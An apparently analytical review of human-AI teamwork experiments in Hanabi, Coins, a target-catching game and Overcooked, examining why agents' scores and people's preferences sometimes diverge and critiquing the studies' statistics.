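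The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 off-belief agents, 21.7 for level 5 agents and 26.2 for human pairs. Casual players would probably have a smaller gap than these human pairs, who played on a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

The difference between people and the level 5 agent comes largely from what players call a finesse, where a player hints at one card to get their partner to play a different one. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked at cases where someone received a colour hint and immediately played a card that no hint had pointed to. Based on the literal information, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The level 5 agent seldom made such plays, possibly because off-belief learning treats every hint as the product of a fixed policy, which may prevent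 a hint about one card from signalling another.

A player who expects a finesse could find that even a high-scoring agent doesn't act on what a hint implies. The level 5 agent averaged 24.16 points when playing with itself, while the human games averaged 18.52.

How an agent chooses its hints also affects how well people play. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games between 228 people and three hand-written agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person, and the third, called Outer, did not. People's plays were similarly risky with all three agents, as measured by the literal information, but 34.4% of plays failed with Outer and as few as 14.4% with one of the others. Two participants made over half of the plays, but Outer's higher failure rate also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents.

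### The 2021 experiment

These results all concern scores and failed plays. Siu and colleagues asked whether people would like playing with an agent designed for unfamiliar partners. They expected Other-Play to outscore SmartBot, the highest-scoring rule-based agent in their survey with 23.0 points in self-play, and to be the more popular partner.

Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The experiment was single-blind, so participants didn't know which agent they had, and the researchers varied which came first. Sessions took place by video call and lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer won another $50, so participants had some reason to care about the score.

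Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). At the end of the session, participants compared the two agents on eight questions. On average, they preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also thought it played better, was a more reliable partner and understood the game better. All seven differences were significant after a correction for asking several questions. Mental workload showed no clear difference, but some people reported a low workload with Other-Play after they had given up on working with it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

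The ratings after each game were less one-sided. They favoured SmartBot on teamwork and comfort, but agreement with the statement "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the two agents, even though people said they trusted SmartBot more when they compared the two directly. The game score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how well people thought the team was playing, and it did not correlate significantly with how well they thought the agent was playing.

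Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice. Their total scores over three games with each agent were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, but only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

### Experts and novices

The dislike of Other-Play came mainly from experienced players. Siu and colleagues divided the participants by self-rated experience into 19 experts and 10 novices. The two groups rated SmartBot about equally, and novices rated both agents similarly. Experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on teamwork, comfort, the team's play, and how well player and agent understood each other's intentions. All of these differences except the one for the team's play were larger than one standard deviation.

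These differences may be less certain than they look. Judging by the tests' degrees of freedom, the researchers seem to have counted each person's three games as separate observations, although one person's ratings tend to be alike. Differences this large would probably still be significant with one observation per person, but a sample of ten novices is small. The researchers also had no independent measure of skill, so they grouped people by self-reported experience.

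Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. Conventions fit this explanation well, since an expert who uses a colour hint to mean "play this card" will get poor results from an agent that reads it as "save this card", while a novice may have no firm expectation of how the agent will read it. Experts may also be better at spotting real mistakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants rated whole games rather than individual moves.

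As further support, the researchers note that experience correlated significantly with score for SmartBot but not for Other-Play. However, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, a difference far too small to show that experience mattered more with one agent than with the other.

About two-thirds of the participants counted as experts, so a study of mostly casual players might have found a much weaker overall preference.

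### Checking the inference

The experiment gives fairly solid evidence that these participants rated the two agents very differently, but weaker evidence that the agents scored equally well, although people often summarise it as showing both. If the agents really had the same average score, a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up about 71% of the time (p = 0.709). This doesn't show that the averages were the same, which would take an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

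The study could also easily have missed a true difference of two or three points per game, because it had only 29 participants and their results varied widely. For ten of them, the totals with the two agents differed by 17 to 57 points, or roughly 6 to 19 points per game. If Other-Play was slightly worse, that might explain part of the dislike, but not the answers of the three people who did much better with it.

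MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, overstated the preference in its article about the study, which reported that "all 29 participants" had expressed a clear preference for the rule-based agent. The paper claims only that the average answer differed significantly from neutral, which could be true even if several people preferred Other-Play. The article is more useful on what annoyed people. Strange or apparently illogical moves damaged trust most, and one participant described SmartBot as dumb but workable.

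The comparison also involved only one agent of each kind. *The Hanabi Challenge* explains that SmartBot tracks what everyone knows by assuming the other players follow its rules too, so it wasn't designed for unfamiliar partners. People may have liked SmartBot's particular habits, and another rule-based agent might have done much worse.

The experiment also didn't include a human partner, so it can't show how either agent compared with an ordinary stranger. A separate Hanabi study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), had 94 people play with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The 2021 experiment tested only one early learned agent, so its result can't show whether people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* later compared measurable properties of AI partners with the preferences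 of 241 people in a larger Hanabi experiment.

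## Agents that take the human's share of the work or the payoff

Experienced Hanabi players probably disliked Other-Play because they couldn't follow its hints. But people may also dislike a partner they understand, if it leaves them little to do or takes points they were about to earn. Two sets of experiments tested agents that did this. In a game of catching targets, the person and the agent shared a team score. In Coins, each player had a separate score and could gain at the other's expense, so people had a financial reason to object to a selfish partner.

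### The target-interception game

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) built a game in which a person and an AI agent catch moving targets inside a circle. Targets enter at the edge, travel in a straight line and disappear when caught or when they leave the circle. Each is worth between 0 and 15 points, and low values are more common. The person clicks on a target and the program steers their avatar to it by the best path, so the skill lies in choosing targets. Markers show which target each player is chasing, and the screen shows the team's score next to the two individual scores.

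One condition allowed at most 5 targets on screen, and the other allowed at most 15. With 5, the two players often compete for the same target. Catching targets quickly doesn't bring new ones sooner, because a replacement appears only when the caught target would have left the circle anyway. So every target the agent catches leaves one fewer for the person.

All five agents use the same planner. It compares every sequence of up to three catches and picks the most valuable, giving less weight to later catches because better targets may appear in the meantime. It changes its plan only if a new one is at least 20% better. In pilot tests, a lower threshold made the agent look erratic and a higher one made it look rigid. The agents differ in which targets they consider, how they value them and how soon they move on.

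| Agent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans without information about the person's target, and so may chase the same one |
| Omit | Leaves out the person's target and any others the person will catch on the way to it |
| Divide | Follows Omit's rule, and considers only targets it can catch in the half of the circle away from the person |
| Delay | Follows Omit's rule, and pauses before each new target for about as long as the person has been pausing |
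| Bottom-Feeder | Follows Omit's rule, but goes for the least valuable targets first |

The analysis covers 287 people recruited online. Each person played with two of the five agents, for three minutes per agent in each condition. The agents had new colours and names in the second condition so people would judge them afresh. After playing with both agents in a condition, participants rated them on eight statements and chose the one they preferred to play with. Everyone received $5, apparently regardless of score, so losing a target to the agent meant fewer points but not less money.

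### A high score that few people chose

With few targets, the team score was highest with Ignorant and nearly as high with Omit. People chose Ignorant in only 20% of its pairings with other agents, but chose Omit in 65%.

| Agent | Share of choices, at most 5 targets | Share of choices, at most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
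| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

The 287 people were spread over ten possible pairs, so each percentage is based on roughly 115 choices. Bottom-Feeder's lead over Omit when there are few targets could therefore easily be due to chance, but Ignorant's deficit is far too large to be explained that way.

The Ignorant agent caught more points than any other agent in both conditions, and people caught fewer with it than with any other agent. The team score adds the two together, so it can't show that some of the agent's points were ones its partner would otherwise have caught.

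The dislike had little to do with how well people understood the agents. The agents' ratings differed on every statement except "I understood the bot's intentions", presumably because the markers showed what each agent was chasing. People rated Ignorant lower as a teammate and found it less easy and less fun to play with, but when there were few targets, they considered it as competent as Divide and Delay.

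Most of the dislike could have been avoided with little or no loss in score, at least in this game. Omit uses the same planner but stays away from the targets its partner is about to catch. Among people who had played with both, 82% chose Omit over Ignorant when there were few targets, and 71% did when there were many. With many targets, Omit's teams also scored slightly higher, though that difference could easily be chance.

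None of this is direct evidence about training on a team score, because the researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand. Ignorant also plans for its own catches as if it were alone. An agent trained with the team's points as its reward might learn that chasing the partner's target wastes time.

Agents that gave way to the person weren't always popular. Bottom-Feeder did well when targets were scarce, because it picked up the ones a person would probably skip. With 15 targets on screen, it chased nearly worthless ones while valuable ones escaped, and people rated it the least competent of the five agents. Divide was the most popular agent in that condition, perhaps because half the circle held enough good targets to keep it useful.

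### Unequal scores and steals

To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts a choice between two partners from the differences between them. They measured score inequality as the absolute difference between the person's score and the agent's. They also counted "steals", in which the agent caught a target that the person had marked first.

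Bayes factors compare how well the data fit with an effect and without one. A value of 1 is neutral, and values above 10 are strong evidence of an effect. With few targets, people tended to reject agents with more steals or more score inequality, and the Bayes factors were over 8,000 for steals and 7 for inequality. With many targets, the Bayes factor was 272 for inequality but only 2.5 for steals, which matter less when the person can easily find another target. People also minded a score gap less when they were ahead of the agent.

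Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect of its own. Mayer's group concludes that performance did not drive preferences, but the Bayes factors for these scores lay between 0.8 and 1.4, too close to 1 to rule out an effect. The measures also overlap. When the agent is ahead, inequality is the agent's score minus the person's, so someone who only wanted a high score for themselves would also tend to choose the agent with the smaller gap.

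People's choices are better evidence that they wanted more than a high personal score. They scored highest with Delay when targets were scarce and with Bottom-Feeder when targets were plentiful, but in those conditions they chose Delay only half the time and Bottom-Feeder 44% of the time. The results for Delay also complicate the idea that people simply want equal scores. Its pauses were meant to bring the agent's score closer to the person's, but only 23% of people chose it over Omit when targets were scarce. Perhaps a partner that hesitates looks unhelpful, even if it leaves more for the person to do.

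Together, the objective measures predicted 62% of choices correctly, against 50% for guessing. But Ignorant appears in four of the ten pairs, so a rule that always picks its rival in those pairs and guesses in the rest would be right about 62% of the time with few targets and 61% with many, if all pairs were equally common. The objective measures may therefore have captured little more than people's dislike of Ignorant.

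Ratings predicted 84% of choices with few targets and 81% with many. The best predictors were feeling like a team and having a similar playing style when there were few targets, and fun and ease of play when there were many. How competent the agent seemed had no clear effect in either condition.

Part of the ratings' advantage probably comes from their timing. Participants rated the two agents side by side just before choosing between them, so anyone who already had a favourite could have rated it higher on everything. Still, their written comments are consistent with the ratings, often describing an agent as a good or bad teammate. One participant liked an agent because it "seemed to just let me get any of the targets that I wanted".

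### Equal shares and fair shares

People who reject an agent that does most of the work may think the division is unfair, or they may want to take part. Some research outside this game supports each explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration* interprets its results mainly as a sign that people want to contribute. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to share everyday activities with AI agents, similarly found that their judgements reflected the value of taking part as well as trust and financial benefit.

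*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which dividing tasks unequally made people in teams with an agent less satisfied with their working relationships. The paper's own experiments show how hard it can be to express fairness as a formula. Participants decorated cookies on a computer while a simulated robot decided which kind each team member would work on. They believed their teammate was another participant, but it was a program.

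One version of the robot aimed only for efficiency. A second tried to match work to skills and preferences equally well for every team member. In a test with six people, this calculated fairness did not match what the participants considered fair. Chang's group then designed a third version that balanced efficiency with equity, and a test with seven people suggested that they would find it fairer and prefer it.

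These tests had so few participants that they are useful mainly for generating ideas. Everyone also worked with the efficient version first, so practice or fatigue could have influenced the comparison. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about using score inequality to measure fairness. A skilled player may think it fair to score more than a slow agent, and a beginner may not mind scoring less as long as the agent leaves their targets alone.

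Fairness conflicts with efficiency more often in some teams than in others. Chang and colleagues simulated 500,000 teams whose members had random abilities and preferences. In only about 1.4% of these teams, the fair and efficient versions differed in calculated fairness by at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Coins

A fair division matters more when each player keeps their own points. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024) studied this with the game Coins in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*. Two players of different colours move around a small room where coins in their two colours appear at random, and they collect coins by stepping onto them. In Studies 2 and 3, the researchers added 2 points to every payoff from Study 1 so that nobody could lose points.

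| Coin collected | Study 1: collector | Study 1: other player | Studies 2 and 3: collector | Studies 2 and 3: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

Taking any coin benefits the collector in the short term. But under the Study 1 payoffs, if both players take every coin they can reach, about half the coins are the wrong colour and the gains and losses cancel out. The players do best together if each collects only their own colour.

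The researchers trained agents by self-play and varied how much each one valued the other player's reward. An agent learned to maximise

U = r(self) × cos θ + r(other) × sin θ

where r(self) is its own reward and r(other) is the other player's. At θ = 0°, only its own reward counts, so the agent is selfish. At θ = 45°, both rewards have the same weight, about 0.71, and the agent is prosocial. Under the Study 1 payoffs, taking a coin of the other player's colour is worth +1 to a selfish agent and 0.71 × (1 − 2) = −0.71 to a prosocial one.

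During training, selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their combined reward stayed around zero. Prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but their combined reward rose markedly.

McKee's group also made an error-prone, or "trembling", version of each agent by replacing half of its actions with random ones. They then had steady and trembling versions of both the selfish and the prosocial agent, four in all.

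In Study 1, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After each round, they used five-point scales to rate how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. After every second round, participants said which of the last two agents they preferred. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people and the new payoffs. In Study 3, 301 people each played a round with one agent and rated it. They then chose whether to play another round with it or alone, a test called partner choice. Participants in all three studies earned a bonus that depended on their score.

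### Warmth, scores and preferences

Participants preferred prosocial agents to selfish ones, and perceived warmth strongly predicted these preferences. In Study 1, each extra point of perceived warmth relative to the other agent multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23, and each extra point of competence multiplied them by 0.78. The Study 3 ratios below are for the odds of continuing to play with the agent.

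| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No significant effect |
| R² using the participant's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| R² using warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

R² measures how well a model accounts for people's preferences, with 1 as a perfect fit. Study 3 uses a different version of R², so the figures are best compared within a column. In every study, the two ratings together accounted for preferences better than the participant's own score did.

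Unlike in the target game, the participants' own scores clearly predicted which partner they preferred. In Study 1, each extra point multiplied the odds of preferring a partner by 1.12, so a ten-point advantage roughly tripled them. The result held in all three studies, even when the model also included warmth and competence.

Participants in Study 1 had a good financial reason to dislike a selfish agent. They earned 10 cents per point, so they lost 20 cents whenever the agent took a coin of their colour. At the published settings, about 18 coins would appear in a round, around nine of them in the participant's colour. An agent that took four of those nine would cost the participant 80 cents, more than the average bonus of about 62 cents per round.

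Warmth predicted preferences even when the researchers held score constant, but people may still have been choosing for the money. A score from a one-minute round depends heavily on where coins happen to appear, and McKee and colleagues showed participants only the last three coin collections, with no running total. People may well have learned more about how an agent would treat them in the next round from its conduct than from their last score. If so, rating an agent as "well-intentioned" was partly a forecast of future payoffs. The experiments can't separate an interest in those payoffs from a dislike of selfishness for its own sake.

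People may also have liked the prosocial agents partly because they were easy to exploit. One participant wrote of a clumsy partner, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", then expressed some guilt. Others were angry with selfish agents, and one found a partner's aggressive play "very annoying". Testing whether people still prefer a prosocial agent that defends its own coins would help distinguish liking a fair partner from liking an easy target.

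In Coins, score and popularity diverge if the score is the agent's own reward, since selfish agents maximised their own reward and people disliked them. The two agree if the score is both players' combined reward, since prosocial agents did better on it in self-play and were also more popular. In the target game, even the team score diverged from popularity, because Ignorant had the best team score with few targets and was still the least popular agent.

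### Why competence counted against an agent

McKee and colleagues expected people to prefer competent agents but found the reverse in Studies 1 and 2. The effect is small. In Study 1, steady agents averaged 3.53 for competence and trembling agents 3.00. With an odds ratio of 0.78, that difference would shift even odds to only about 47 to 53. Prosocial agents averaged 3.52 for warmth and selfish agents 1.75, a difference that corresponds to odds of about four to one.

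A likely reason is that a selfish agent uses its skill against its partner. It collects more of the participant's coins when it makes no errors than when half its moves are random. Participants did prefer the trembling selfish agent to the steady one. They also rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial agents (3.42 against 3.10), which suggests that some took "competent" to mean good at winning points for oneself.

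McKee's group suggests that the tutorial or instructions may have led people to see selfishness as competence by emphasising competition, or that the result may be specific to these agents and their settings. People may also see incompetent partners as warmer. Trembling agents got slightly higher warmth ratings in Study 1 (2.73 against 2.55), but the statistical model already controls for perceived warmth, so this can't easily explain the remaining effect of competence.

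If the problem is skill used for selfish aims, greater competence should make people view selfish agents less favourably and prosocial ones more favourably. The published models include a single effect of competence for all the agents, so they can't test this. A simple check would be to estimate the effect separately for each group.

The result may not generalise. Competence had no significant effect on whether people kept playing in Study 3, although one choice per person is a less sensitive test than repeated comparisons. The effect of competence was unclear in the target game, where a skilled partner helps the team. *Social perception in human-AI teams* (2023) reports two studies in which perceived warmth and competence both affected how receptive people were to an AI teammate. Competence was particularly important for whether people accepted the teammate and used its knowledge. In one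 of the studies, which used laboratory teams, a person secretly played the AI.

The finding about warmth seems more robust. Study 2 repeated it with new participants and payoffs, and Study 3 extended it to a choice with consequences. No other group appears to have repeated the Coins experiments, but related work also finds that warmth matters. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2026) varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a trust game, which tests how far people rely on a partner to treat them well. The 400 participants trusted the AI partners less than the human ones overall, especially when the partners were low in warmth. *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions* found that both qualities affect trust in AI agents, though people generally consider them less important in an AI than in a person.

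Neither the target game nor Coins included human partners, so they can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person who behaved the same way. The trust results suggest they might have been. But *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, rated their teammates as similarly fair and trustworthy whether or not the researchers had labelled one of them as an AI. Those teammates seemed cooperative to most participants, however, and a label might matter more when the partner is greedy, like Ignorant or the selfish agents in Coins.

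## Overcooked: agents that do not adapt to the human's plan

In the target game, people disliked an agent that caught targets they were about to reach. Overcooked has no individual scores, so an agent cannot take points from its partner, but it can still block them or ruin their plan. The team may score well anyway, either because the person gives up their plan and works around the agent or because the agent does most of the cooking.

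### When the person gives way

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues noticed people working around their agents. The team had 60 people play all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. One agent had trained by self-play, another with a population of agents that were also learning, and the third with a program that imitated recorded human play. In Coordination Ring, a narrow loop around a central counter, the first two agents usually played as if both cooks would go round in one particular direction. People had no such preference, so they often ran into the agent, which kept colliding with them until they gave way. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that when two cooks head for the same square, neither moves.

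Over time, people learned the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, the same two agents always carried a finished soup right and then down, even if someone was standing in the top right corner. People could learn to stay out of that corner.

The agent trained with imitated human play scored significantly higher with people than the two rigid agents, but its lead was smaller than in tests with a human proxy agent. Carroll's group suspects that people had worked out how to get good results from the rigid agents, which the proxy could not do. A rigid agent's good score with people may therefore partly reflect their effort to adapt to it. The experiment measured only the score, so it can't show whether people minded making that effort.

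An agent can also cause problems by doing most of the work. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) report that people in early tests felt uncomfortable when the agent was much faster than they were and left them little to contribute. For the main experiment, the researchers slowed the agent to roughly human speed by making it stand still for seven timesteps before each action.

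The team's score can't reveal this problem. A simple check would be to let the agent cook alone. If it scored almost as well as the team, the person had added little. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* compares the team's score with what people score on their own. That shows whether the agent helps the person, but the person could still have nothing useful to do.

### Fictitious co-play

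One remedy for rigidity is to train agents with more varied partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a two-stage method for this, called fictitious co-play (FCP).

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save three versions of each, from before training, from the point where it earns half its final reward, and from the end.
2. Freeze all these versions and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

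Because the frozen partners never adjust, the new agent has to adapt to them. Separate training runs produce partners with different habits, such as which way they go round an obstacle, and the early versions represent people who are still learning. Without the early versions, the agent's average fell from 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7 with a human proxy, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

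In an online experiment with 114 people, the FCP agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, with a population of agents, or with a model that imitates human play. Participants also strongly preferred it to all three, so score and preference agreed.

### A partner who wants tomato soup

FCP varies how its practice partners cook, but all of them train on the same reward. Yu and colleagues show why this matters with a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but a mixed soup earns nothing. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns more in the same time, and every partner in the FCP pool learned to make only onion soup.

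Suppose a person prefers tomatoes and puts one in the pot. The FCP agent has never had a partner who did this, and it keeps adding onions. The soup is now worthless, and the person's walk to fetch the tomato was wasted.

To measure the effect of not adapting, the researchers paired agents with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. The FCP agent averaged 16 points, and two other methods designed to produce varied partners did little better, at 20 and 23. Here the FCP agent fails on both score and the person's wishes, rather than trading one for the other, because it never learned how to respond to tomatoes.

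### Training with hidden preferences

The remedy proposed by Yu and colleagues is to give practice partners preferences of their own. Each partner has a hidden reward

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

where each φ records a type of event, such as picking up a tomato or putting an onion in a pot, and each w is a random weight for how much the partner likes or dislikes it. In Distant Tomato, for instance, picking up a tomato could be worth 0, 10 or 20 points to the partner, and putting an onion in a pot −10, 0 or 10.

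The researchers first trained 36 such partners, each alongside another agent trying to raise the ordinary game score. They kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most and added 18 partners trained only for the game score. They then trained a new agent with partners from this pool. Its reward was based on the game and included no term for pleasing its partner. The agent learned to cook tomato soup because that is how to score with a partner who won't use onions. It averaged 278 points with the scripted tomato partner.

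Yu's group proves that for any fixed strategy, some hidden reward would lead a partner to play that way. The proof doesn't cover people who change their strategy as they play. In practice, the method also depends on designers listing the right events. McDonald and Gonzalez's Behavior Shaping method instead lets people control the agent's behaviour directly.

Yu and colleagues tested four agents with 60 volunteers, 12 in each of five kitchens. More than 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked. All of them first played freely with the four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games, trying to score as high as possible. Each score below is the mean across the agent's two possible starting positions.

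| Kitchen | Hidden-preference agent | Highest-scoring rival | Agent people ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 330 | Hidden-preference |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 188 | A rival |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 136 | Hidden-preference |
| Distant Tomato | 319 | 336 | Hidden-preference |
| Many Orders | 383 | 324 | Hidden-preference |

The first row may contain an error, since the paper lists the same average and standard deviation for two agents in one starting position.

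In the Distant Tomato kitchen, people's favourite agent had the lowest average score of the four, but this is weak evidence of a gap between score and rating because the rankings and scores come from different kinds of play. People ranked the agents after experimenting freely, when they could see what happened if they used tomatoes. They then played for points, and onions were the better choice. In games where people preferred onions, the hidden-preference agent averaged 340 and the FCP agent 344, so the hidden-preference agent's flexibility made little difference. The favourite's overall deficit of 17 points could also be due to chance, since scores in this kitchen had standard deviations of about 60 to 80 points.

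The result for Coordination Ring is harder to explain. Participants said that being blocked annoyed them most there, and only the hidden-preference agent made way for them. Yet they ranked it below an agent trained with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which is similar to FCP but rewards the practice partners for behaving differently from one another.

A possible reason comes from *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), which analysed games and questionnaires from 130 people. In one kitchen, an MEP agent was rated well because it always moved around the kitchen counterclockwise, which made it easy to adapt to. Yu and colleagues trained their own MEP agents, which may not have moved this way. Still, the finding suggests people don't mind a rigid partner much if its routine is simple and leaves them room to work.

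### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but suggested another way to make agents less rigid. They wondered whether one agent that had to cope with arbitrary kitchens would learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

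The program starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens. It places onions, dishes, pots and serving areas at random, keeps everything the cooks need within reach, and sometimes rotates the result. The cross-environment agent trained by ordinary self-play in the generated kitchens, but never in the five standard ones. Jha's group also fine-tuned a version for another 100 million timesteps in the kitchen where people would play with it.

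This might help because an agent in a single kitchen can memorise a route. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always went clockwise and another counterclockwise, and they struggled to work together. A memorised route is useless when the pots move every game, so the agent has to learn what pots and onions are for. It may then also cope better when a partner makes it leave its usual route.

The main comparison was with E3T, the leading method for training in a single kitchen. It uses self-play, but makes about half of the partner's behaviour random and trains a second network to predict the partner's next action. The E3T, FCP and self-play agents had all trained in the test kitchens.

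Eighty people took part, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. They played 200-timestep rounds with the agents in random order. After each round they rated the agent on seven points:

- how well it adapted to them
- how consistent it was
- how human-like it was
- how often it got in their way
- how frustrating it was
- how much they enjoyed playing with it
- how well it coordinated with them

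E3T scored highest with people, followed by the two cross-environment agents, then the self-play and FCP agents. But people rated the two cross-environment agents best overall, and the fine-tuned version's lead over E3T in the ratings was significant (p < 0.01, t = 3.12). People found the cross-environment agents the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable, and the least frustrating.

The score and the ratings do disagree here, but the difference in ratings is better supported than E3T's lead in score, because the paper gives a significance test for the first and not the second. The seven ratings also aren't independent of each other. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, was about 0.87. A person who was annoyed with an agent probably marked it down on most of the questions.

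### Collisions

The cross-environment agent also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues think it had learned a general habit of keeping out of its partner's way, which would help in almost any kitchen.

Collisions could easily lower ratings more than they lower the score. A blocked step wastes one of each cook's 200 timesteps, and a soup takes 20 timesteps to cook, so the team loses very little if the person soon steps aside. But the person sees every collision and is usually the one who has to move. The complaints about blocking in Yu and colleagues' experiment support this explanation.

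This doesn't prove that collisions caused E3T's lower ratings, because the agents differed in many other ways. A direct test would be to add a rule to one agent that makes it step aside after a collision. If people rated the altered agent higher and its score hardly changed, that would be strong evidence that collisions affect ratings independently of score.

### Does adapting to people cost points?

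Jha and colleagues suggest that the cross-environment agent scored lower because it adapted to people who were playing badly. Going along with a slow plan keeps the score low, while E3T may have focused more on scoring points. This explanation is plausible and fits with people rating E3T as less adaptive, but the researchers didn't test it.

Whether adapting costs points depends on what people do when an agent ignores their plan. Distant Tomato gives a rough idea. With a partner that never stopped adding tomatoes, the flexible agent averaged 278 points and the FCP agent 16. When people cooked onions, the FCP agent averaged 344. Suppose that a share q of the people who start with tomatoes switch to onions as soon as the agent ignores them, and that the rest never do. The inflexible agent then averages

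344q + 16(1 − q)

This is more than 278 only if q is above about 0.8. The calculation combines games with a script and games with people, so the exact figure means little. But it shows that an inflexible agent scores well when nearly everyone gives way, and loses many points when many people don't. People whom experimenters have asked to score highly probably give way quite often. Their flexibility then raises the agent's score, while their ratings may reflect how annoying they found the agent.

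A simpler possible explanation for E3T's higher score is that it had trained more in the test kitchens. It had trained for 3 billion timesteps in each one, while the fine-tuned cross-environment agent had trained there for a thirtieth as long and the basic version had not trained there at all. The cross-environment agents were also still improving when training stopped.

Researchers could compare these explanations by grouping the games according to how well the person played. If adapting to poor strategies lowers scores, E3T's lead should come mostly from games with weak players. If E3T is simply better at the kitchen tasks, it should lead with strong players too.

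### Studies where score and ratings agree

The successor to this study, by Zhang and colleagues, found no such conflict. It combined variety in partners with variety in kitchens. Jha's group had tried this by training E3T across many kitchens, but the resulting agent averaged only 28 points with agents from other training runs in the standard kitchens, against 131 for the ordinary cross-environment agent. Zhang's group instead followed the two stages of FCP and trained both the practice partners and the final agent across generated kitchens. They also trained the final agent to predict what the kitchen would look like after its next action, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

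The resulting agent, CECP, scored highest with people and also came out best on adapting, frustration and getting in the way. The difference in score was statistically significant against all five rivals, including the ordinary cross-environment agent and CoMeDi, a strong earlier agent. In tests with 25 people for *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, CoMeDi was the only agent to score higher with people than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

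CECP's behaviour also gives some reason to doubt that adapting to weak partners lowers the score. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer, right-hand pot holds one. CECP tends to put its onion in the nearer pot when its partner is well trained, presumably because the partner will add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the upper pot and completes that soup itself. Adapting probably earns points here, because at least one soup starts cooking.

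Score and ratings agreed even more clearly in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Its cooking game, Burrito-PO, is similar to Overcooked, but each player sees only a seven-by-seven square of tiles around their own cook, so the partner is often out of sight. The paper's agent, PIP, keeps an estimate of where its partner is and what they are likely to do next, based on what it has seen so far.

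Sixty-six people each played a two-minute game with each of three agents, PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, in random order. GAMMA and GOAT had both trained with partners produced by a generative model, and GOAT's training also included a search for partners that GOAT would do badly with. After each game, people rated the agent on a seven-point scale, and at the end they ranked all three.

| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
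|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 476 | 370 | 356 |
| First choice of | 48 people | 8 people | 10 people |
| Overall rating | 5.27 | 3.18 | 3.45 |
| Predictability | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Adaptability | 4.89 | 3.11 | 3.29 |

PIP's lead over GOAT and GAMMA was significant for the reward, the ranking and every rating category. GOAT scored slightly higher than GAMMA but got lower ratings in all six categories. The researchers didn't test the difference between GOAT and GAMMA, and the 15-point gap in their scores is small given that each average has a standard error of nearly 20.

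### Why the studies differ

Jha's group found a gap and Zhang's did not, although both used the same kitchens (Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring), 200-timestep games and the same survey questions. The most important difference may be that Zhang's group didn't test E3T, the agent whose high score and lower ratings had produced the gap. Their results show that CECP improves on the earlier cross-environment agent, but not that it would outscore E3T or that the gap has closed.

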